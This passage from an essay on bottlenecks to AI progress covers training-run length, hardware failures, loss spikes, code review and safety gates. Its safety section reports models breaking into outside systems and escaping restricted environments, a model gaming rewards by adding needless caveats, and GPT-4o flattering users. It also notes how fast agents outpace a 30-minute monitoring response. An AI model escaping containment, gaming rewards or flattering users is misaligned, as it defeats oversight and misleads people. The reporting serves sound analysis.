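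Another remedy is asynchronous training, in which the chips keep starting new attempts and the program updates the model whenever enough attempts have finished. The chips no longer wait for the slowest attempt, but the data become stale. If the program updates the model every hour, an attempt that took a day began with a version 24 updates old, and the current model might no longer make the same mistakes. The program can correct for this by weighting each action according to how much more or less likely the current model would be to take it, but these weights become erratic as the attempts get older. Throwing out the oldest attempts avoids this problem but mostly discards attempts at the longest tasks, which may be the ones the company cares about most.

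Asynchronous training also cannot reveal the effect of an update any sooner. If an update changes how the model plans a day-long task, the first score for an attempt that used the new plan arrives a day later. A 60-day run fits at most 60 such rounds in sequence. Faster chips, faster tools, or a checker that can score partial work would shorten the rounds. Leading companies rarely disclose how long their reinforcement learning runs take or how much of that time is waiting, so it is hard to tell how much this matters in practice.

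### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at the time and for which it could estimate a training time. Training times for such models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling about every two years. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

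AI companies also acquired many more chips in those years. They could have used them to finish runs of the old size sooner, but they ran bigger jobs instead, as the users of Gustafson's parallel machine did. A company that wanted a result quickly could presumably have had one by accepting a weaker model or taking chips away from other work.

But there is a limit to how long a run is worth doing. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagined a company that wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. If it starts early, it can train for longer, but it has to use the hardware and algorithms of the earlier date. If these improve at a continuous rate of g per year, a run that starts L years before the deadline achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to

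L × e^(−gL)

The best run length is L = 1/g, where g is the rate at which technology improves, so faster improvement makes the best run shorter. With hardware improving at an estimated 0.28 a year and nothing else changing, the best length is 3.6 years. Adding improvements in algorithms reduces it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets as well reduces it to 6.5 months. If the company can spend its growing budget on extra chips during the run but cannot change the algorithm, the best length is 10.2 months.

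Epoch AI has since updated the inputs, and with algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the best length for a run is 8.6 months. The trend towards longer runs would reach that length around May 2027 (confidence interval August 2025 to September 2029). If the trend has held, frontier runs lasted about six months in the spring of 2026. The best length changes little across recent estimates of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. At fourfold, the best length is about seven months.

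Sevilla and colleagues argue that their reasoning applies even though AI companies rarely work to fixed deadlines. Many companies start runs at different times, they say, and the one whose run is closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most computation. They think their figures are probably too high, because a company unsure about the next year should avoid tying up its chips for long. Their model also assumes that companies own their chips. A company that rents a small part of a large supply would do better to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train very briefly on many more chips.

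### What faster progress does to the length of a run

If AI systems speed up research, algorithms will improve faster, and by this argument runs should get shorter. With Epoch AI's inputs and no change in the pace of hardware, the formula gives:

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Best length of a run |
|---|---|
| Recent rate, threefold a year | 261 days |
| 3 times as fast | 102 days |
| 10 times as fast | 32 days |
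| 30 times as fast | 11 days |

Faster algorithmic progress weakens the bottleneck considerably because it makes shorter training runs worthwhile, so companies could train more than a few generations a year. A company whose algorithms improved ten times faster would do a run of about a month. On the same chips, that run would use only an eighth as much computation as a 261-day run, but at that pace better algorithms would make up the difference in about ten weeks. Moving the data for a run the size of the example takes only a day or so, which would not rule out even an 11-day run.

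Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests a similar way to shorten training. It treats months-long training as one of two major obstacles to a rapid acceleration driven by software alone, and estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every six months. At that rate, if training a model to some level takes three months today, reaching the same level on the same chips would take about six weeks half a year from now.

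A company can use that gain to train an equally good model in less time, to train a better model in the same three months, or divide it between the two. Near the latency limit, the time saved also depends on where the gain comes from. If a better algorithm needs only a quarter of the text, the square-root rule that Bergsma and colleagues found implies that the critical batch size halves, so the number of steps at that size falls only by half.

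A more serious weakness is that the formula for the best run length takes the speed of algorithmic progress as given. It shows how long a company's runs should be once its algorithms improve ten times faster, but not whether such a speedup is possible. If researchers can find and check the improvements in small experiments, progress can accelerate without waiting for long runs, and the company can shorten its large runs as that happens. But if some improvements depend on results that only a months-long run can provide, progress will have to wait for those runs, and the company will have little reason to shorten them until progress speeds up.

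## Debugging, loss spikes and hardware failures in long runs

Interruptions make a training run take longer than planned, and a 54-day run on thousands of chips always has some. A chip or cable fails, a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, a bug appears that smaller tests missed, or the loss suddenly jumps. Because the chips have to finish each training step together, one fault usually stops the whole run.

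The main protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and everything else the training program needs to continue. When a run fails, a person or a program has to notice the failure, find the faulty part, take it out of use and restart from the last good checkpoint. The run then repeats every step since that checkpoint.

### From manual to automatic restarts

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the removal of more than 100 servers. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The paper estimates that at least 70 more restarts happened automatically. Meta's logbook of the run records over 40 interruptions within two weeks, according to the survey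 *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

By 2024, long training runs needed much less human work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Yet the run needed significant manual intervention only three times and spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

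At that rate, a single chip would account for one interruption about every six years. A week-long experiment on 64 chips would have roughly a one-in-five chance of being interrupted, so hardware failures are mostly a problem for the largest runs.

*HLAT* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much automatic recovery helps. On Amazon's Trainium chips, the system was up 77.83% of the time in a trial run without automatic recovery and 98.81% of the time in the main run with it. Fifty days of training would take about 64 days at the lower rate and 51 at the higher.

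### How often to save

Frequent saves take up time, but rare saves mean repeating more work after a failure. Suppose each save holds up training for a time s, failures come every M on average, and the program saves at intervals of T. Saving then takes up a share s/T of the time. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so repeated work takes up about T/(2M). The sum is smallest when

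T ≈ √(2 × s × M)

If a run fails every three hours and saving a checkpoint takes one minute, saving every 19 minutes loses the least time. Saving and repeated work then take up about 10.5% of the time, half each. A ten-minute restart after each failure would add another 5.6%.

| Time between failures | Length of a save | Best interval | Time lost, without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
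| 3 hours | 2 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 1.9% |
| 18 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 18 minutes | 2 seconds | 66 seconds | 6.1% |

The Llama 3 run lost less than 10% of its time in total, including restarts, so each save presumably paused training for well under a minute. One way to keep saves short is to have every chip write its own part of the model at the same time.

### Runs on 100,000 chips

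Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. They expect the method used for that job to work badly on 100,000 chips, where they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Restarts take longer on bigger clusters partly because the chips have to reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

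The 18 minutes may be pessimistic for a well-maintained cluster. Meta's job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight chips, a job on 100,000 chips with the same rate would fail every 50 minutes, and ten-minute restarts would leave 80% of the time for training. Failure rates also differ a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 run, which used 16 times as many chips but failed only three times as often.

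Salpekar and colleagues divide the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others keep training. Once repaired, the group copies the current state from a healthy one while the others run the next training step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero and receives the others' combined gradient, so its copy of the model matches theirs again. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three, which they estimate raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. A run that needs 54 days of useful training would then take 68 days instead of 123. They found no significant harm to the model's quality, but they tested this only on 256 chips.

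According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), the company saves time on diagnosis by quickly removing any suspect machines, because thousands of chips could sit idle while engineers looked for the exact fault. Its system can also undo recent code changes. A three-month job on 9,600 chips reached up to 97% effective training time. Often, no hardware needs replacing. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from 19 large ByteDance jobs, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and from a 256-chip study, where it could resolve 73%.

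### Wrong numbers without an error message

A damaged chip can also keep running but return wrong results, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied such faults in controlled experiments on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The faults could cause brief jumps in the loss, invalid numbers that spread through the model, or lasting changes to the parameters. The paper's proposed defence looks for suspicious updates and recomputes the latest training step when it finds one.

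If nobody catches a hardware error at once, finding its source can take far longer than an ordinary restart. In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, about one in twenty of the total. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta now also has servers repeat an identical piece of training and compares the results, which should match every time on a healthy machine.

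### Loss spikes

The loss normally falls during training, but sometimes it jumps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push a model's test scores close to random guessing.

Google saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler optimiser mid-run, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

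*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, gives an unusually full record of a recent run. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and trained for 450,000 steps. After a loss spike, the team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times they had to go back further. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, less than 1% of the run.

In the worst stretch, around step 199,555, the loss jumped twentyfold, to about 18, and the program went back to step 199,500. Six of the repeated attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there. Going back to step 196,000 solved the problem, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, until a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them.

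The team lets the monitoring program retry without limit so that repeated failures alert an engineer, who decides how far to go back. The program checks the loss every half hour. If every attempt had to wait for the next check, forty attempts could have taken up to 20 hours. The rollback that finally worked went back only 500 steps further, and an AI system that watched the run continuously could have tried it much sooner.

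### Why spikes are hard to prevent

Researchers disagree about what causes loss spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two early spikes to faulty data, such as a single token repeated through an entire passage. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that, in small models, skipping the batches with high loss only delayed the trouble. It attributed the spikes to an instability in the parameters and the optimiser's stored values. For large runs, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism as an open problem.

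Results from the smaller K2-Horizon models suggest that data alone can't explain why runs need rollbacks. Two of the models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the same text in the same order, but the 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks and the other needed 13. The 7-billion-parameter model had twice the learning rate, which may have contributed. But a 3.7-billion-parameter model with an even higher learning rate, trained on the same text in a different order, needed only one rollback. So a run with few rollbacks at one size is weak evidence that a run at the next size will also have few.

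Some remedies work before anyone fully understands them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts. Simple rollbacks did not stop loss spikes from recurring. The spikes always came with extreme values in the specialised parts, and the routing seemed to make these values worse. When a spike occurs, DeepSeek's program now goes back a short way and temporarily uses slightly older parameters to choose the routes. Training is about 20% slower while this is active. DeepSeek also capped some of the values inside the model. The company reports that both techniques keep training stable, but that it cannot fully explain why.

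Other recent runs had hardly any spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one spike in the whole run and credits detailed monitoring of the model's internal signals, which let the team correct developing problems. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports none for a model with 400 billion parameters, trained with the Muon optimiser and extra normalisation to keep values inside the model in range. Neither team trained a second full-size model without its precautions, so it is hard to say how much of the stability was due to them rather than luck. In 2024, Llama 3 used a more conventional recipe and also had few spikes, none of which needed intervention.

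### Finding a bug by repeated tests

Software bugs can delay a training run more than a broken chip does. While training the open model BLOOM on 384 chips, its developers lost one or two a week with little effect, because spare machines took over automatically. But full disks and a bug that froze the data-loading program caused outages of 5 to 10 hours, according to *BLOOM* (2022).

Suppose a team has made 64 changes to its training program since the last successful run, and one of them makes the new version go wrong after six hours on the full cluster. The team can run the program with only the first 32 changes to learn which half contains the faulty one, then keep halving the remaining changes until one is left. This takes six tests, and each depends on the result of the one before, so the search takes 36 hours however fast the engineers think.

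With more chips, they can test several versions at once:

| Tests at a time | Rounds | Time | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 hours | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 hours | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 12 hours | 14 |
| 63 | 1 | 6 hours | 63 |

Testing everything at once takes six hours and about ten times the compute.

The team can avoid most of that delay if it can switch each change on and off separately. It numbers the changes from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary and starts six runs at the same time. The first run includes every change whose first digit is 1, the second every change whose second digit is 1, and so on. The runs that fail show which digits of the faulty change's number are 1, so the team can identify the change after six hours, with no more tests than the step-by-step search. This method fails if later changes rely on earlier ones, if two changes cause the fault together, or if the fault comes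 and goes.

The fault takes the remaining six hours to appear. Engineers can sometimes shorten this wait too, by reproducing the fault on a smaller or cheaper system. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that imitates a 100,000-chip job on ordinary processors, leaving out the arithmetic. They used it to find that the procedure for agreeing which groups were healthy would take 9 seconds at full scale, and they cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. On the real cluster, the procedure took just as long as they had predicted from the imitation.

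### What faster engineers could save

AI engineers cannot stop chips from failing, but they can test them more strictly and remove weak ones early. The developers of TeleChat2, a Chinese language model, tightened their inspection and replacement standards. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports that failures then came four days apart on average, with a longest gap of 21 days. Faster thinking also cannot shorten the machine time spent restarting and repeating lost work, though better software can.

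Most of that saving has already happened on the best-run clusters. If a run spends 95% of its time on useful training, perfect recovery would shorten it by only 5%. There is more to gain on clusters of 100,000 chips, where even Meta's improved method loses a fifth of the time.

AI engineers could probably save more time on the unusual faults that automatic recovery doesn't handle. When a search for the cause takes three days, people spend part of that time reading logs, sleeping or waiting for a colleague who knows the code. With AI engineers, this part would shrink to almost nothing. The search also includes waiting for the fault to reappear, which an engineer can shorten more by designing a better test than by thinking faster. It's unclear how much time each part takes, since published reports usually give the number of interruptions but not the duration of each stage of the repair.

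Preventing spikes is harder, because it requires knowledge nobody has yet. AI researchers could test explanations on small models, where runs are short, and many spikes may have causes that show up there. But finding an instability that appears only in the largest models would still take a large run, and confirming that the remedy works would take another.

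## Human approvals, safety tests, data labelling and feedback from users

A company may not want to release a model even if its training run finished without a fault. Before and after the run, people read the code, judge the model's answers, test it for dangerous behaviour and decide whether to continue. After release, users find problems that the tests missed. At each of these steps, work waits until somebody approves it or enough evidence comes in.

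Some of the delay from approvals, safety tests, data labelling and user feedback is time people spend thinking, which an AI system could in principle do faster, and some is time spent waiting for a busy colleague. These delays last only as long as companies want humans to do the job. But sometimes the work has to wait for something to happen in the world, such as a user running into a fault, and faster thinking cannot shorten that wait.

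### Code review

At most software companies, a programmer submits a finished change as a pull request (a proposal to merge it into the shared code), and a colleague approves it or asks for corrections. Reviewers look mainly for bugs and for code that will cause trouble later. Bugs in AI training code can be especially harmful because they can waste a whole training run. A two-hour review before a seven-day run saves time on average if it prevents more than one wasted run in 84.

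He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To isolate the effect of AI, they compared the change in each developer's output after that person started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate from this comparison was a smaller, 1.46-fold increase.

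The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company managed mostly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

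AI-written changes also took longer in review than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI had written the code.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the revert rate does not capture many defects or the slow decay of a codebase. The company also gave staff unlimited AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

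A larger study found that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote much more than the amount of software they released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents, with each figure including the gains from the earlier tools. But these developers had only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works.

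Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, half the value that Kwa used for poor substitutes. To see how severe this is, suppose that code C and human work H matter equally and both start at 1. With this elasticity, output is

Y = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

If C rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by 26%. The equal weights are invented, so the closeness of these figures to the observed 30% proves little. The human work also includes deciding what to build and testing it, and most projects on GitHub have nothing to do with AI research.

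*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, though this gap vanishes when the data are weighted by contributor. Among people the study calls fleet operators, presumably those who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Leading companies keep their training code private and may review it more strictly. But in the public evidence, people have mostly accepted code with less human review when AI wrote more of it, so review limits speed less than the number of human reviewers would suggest.

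### Safety tests and permission to proceed

Before a company releases a model, testers check whether it could help with serious crimes such as cyberattacks and whether it stays within the limits people set for it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically schedule such evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. People then decide whether the results are good enough. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, as of 2025 a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

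Public dates give a rough idea of how long this takes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker*. Updates may go through faster. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that clearance for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took only the last few weeks before its release. These dates don't show how much of the time went on tests and how much on repairs.

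In 2026, after models under test broke into outside computer systems, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments, some of which still needed manual review at the end of August.

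OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, so its researchers could learn from those experiments while the large run was on hold. Two weeks without one kind of training therefore probably delayed progress by less than two weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models and lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses total 25 days, roughly a third of the time between late July and the start of October, though they did not stop all the same work.

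AI systems did some of the work that ended the second pause. Teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. So faster AI can also shorten the wait at a safety gate, but outside confirmation is slower. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but in late October the two organisations had still not verified the fixes.

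Both companies also delayed new models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. No incident prompted this, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

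The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Some safeguards use computing power rather than adding days of delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers, so a fixed stock of chips can support about 17% less of that use. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that works 30 times faster than a person can do 15 hours of human work in that time. As agents get faster, a false alarm leads to more lost work, and a real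 breach can go further before anyone reacts.

OpenAI now also requires an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, before wider internal use. It argues that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to Mathur, these would make companies assess risks before they start training a frontier model and let regulators block the training.

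Such an assessment could take the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for training would have to argue that the training run itself is safe. If that argument needs evidence about the previous model, the company has to finish that model, study it and get the case accepted before the next run can start, so all three steps are on the critical path.

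### Labels, graders and repeated rounds

Human labellers provide judgements that are hard to write down as rules, such as which of two answers is more helpful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train on such judgements. People compared short clips of a simulated robot, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the robot's program learned to behave in ways the model predicted people would prefer. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

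One round of labels is often not enough. As the model improves, it produces answers unlike those the labellers saw, and the predictions become less reliable. So the developers collect comparisons of the new answers, update the predictor, train the model again, and repeat. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) updated their models about once a week with fresh labels. Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) also collected labels in weekly batches for *Llama 2* and trained five successive versions.

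Suppose a model needs five rounds of human feedback, each with three days of labelling and four of training. If the training took no time, the total would fall from 35 days to 15. More labellers could shorten each round, but they could not start the second round until the first had produced a new model to judge.

AI graders can cut labelling time to minutes. *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), replaced human labels for harmfulness with a model's own judgements, based on a short list of written principles. Much current reinforcement learning uses environments, which are tasks with a program or model to score attempts. People then spend less time judging answers and more time checking that the environments reward the right thing.

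This checking had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by the spring of 2026, when the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide about each one it flagged. In February the company had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards, for example by adding too many caveats to score well on honesty. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating.

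To see what flawed environments can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems to get a better score. The company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The month of checking may well have prevented something worse than a month's delay, although Anthropic admits that its checks still miss some flawed environments. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

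### Faults that appear only in use

Some faults get past all of these checks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Within two days, complaints and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The rollback began on 28 April and took about a day.

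User feedback probably also helped cause the fault. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A slower release would not necessarily have helped, because no test checked for the fault and the testers' doubts carried too little weight.

Longer tasks create new faults that tests before deployment can miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. Because the company tried the model internally first, fewer people were exposed to these faults when it found them.

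A large number of users can reveal rare faults quickly. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases on the first day. Simulated users could expose many such faults during testing if they behave enough like real ones. But adding users doesn't shorten the wait for effects that build up in each person. A company that wants to know how six months of reliance on a model changes people's habits has to wait six months or trust a prediction.

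### Fifteen days of gates in a 60-day cycle

Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days, spending 45 days on research and training and 15 on gates such as human approvals and safety tests. If research and training became 30 times faster, the cycle would take 16.5 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up cannot exceed 4 as long as the gates still take 15 days.

The order of the gates matters too. If there are three gates of five days each, the company could arrange them in several ways:

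| Arrangement | Today | Other work 10 times faster | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three after the work, one at a time | 60 days | 19.5 days | 15 days |
| Two during the work, one at a time, and the third after it | 50 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| All three after the work, at the same time | 50 days | 9.5 days | 5 days |

Moving two gates into the working period saves ten days today. But once the work takes less than ten days, the gates outlast it, and the saving shrinks to nothing as the work gets faster. Running the gates in parallel with one another saves the same amount of time however fast the work is.

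A company can also start on its next model while the last one waits. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such waits to a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulated results, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the reasoning seems right for any requirement that holds up one AI model while researchers are free to work with another.

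There is a good case that gates are avoidable delay when nothing happens during the wait. A change that waits two days in a queue for a ten-minute review gains nothing from the delay. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of changes ended up with no human review, and reverts did not rise.

But at other gates, people find the errors during the wait, as in Anthropic's April freeze and OpenAI's September pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the present delays are far too short, and that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, a faster cycle would mostly leave less time to find problems.

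Whether an approval, test or round of labelling can safely overlap with other work depends on how much harm an error could do in the meantime. A team can start a small run before a colleague has reviewed the code, since a bug would waste only that run. Testers can examine checkpoints of a model while it trains, although they have to repeat the most important tests on the final version. Labellers can judge last week's answers during this week's training, although their judgments will be somewhat out of date. But a check on whether it is safe to start a run or use a model internally has to come first, because doing both at once would expose the company to the danger the check is meant to detect.

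## Shortening experiments with better software

Better software can train a model to the same quality sooner on the chips a company already has, by reducing either the number of training steps or the time each one takes. This eases both the latency limit and the throughput limit. Halving the length of a run halves the researcher's wait for a result and lets the chips do twice as many runs.

A model needs fewer training steps if it learns more from each one. A better optimiser improves the model more with each gradient, a better architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers and connections) lets it learn more from each passage, and better-chosen text contains more worth learning.

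Making each step faster is mostly engineering. Chips often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them, so programmers write kernels, small programs for single operations on the chip, that do more calculation per fetch. They can also store numbers less precisely, which lets the chip move and multiply more of them per second. According to Mintlify's guide to nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, 8-bit numbers make each step slightly less useful but so much faster that the run still takes less time overall.

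On large clusters, programmers can hide communication time by having chips send the results of one calculation while they do the next. In a training run of Llama 405B on Microsoft's Azure service, a step took 1.2734 seconds on 7,168 chips and 1.2712 seconds on 8,192, according to Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster*. The extra chips processed more text without slowing the step down. Even perfect overlap would not remove the few milliseconds that a large model takes to do its matrix multiplications one after another.

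### The NanoGPT speedrun

The fullest public record of such improvements comes from *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The loss is measured on text the model has not seen, from a public collection of web pages called FineWeb. Contestants may change almost anything, including the architecture, optimiser and batch size, but not the stream of text. Because the loss varies a little from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

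The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. His run took 45 minutes in May 2024.

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimiser, Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | A more modern architecture |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Longer passages with a faster attention library |
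| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several smaller changes to attention and the optimisers |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many changes, some of them unpublished elsewhere |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | The 77th record |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Changes found by an automated research system |

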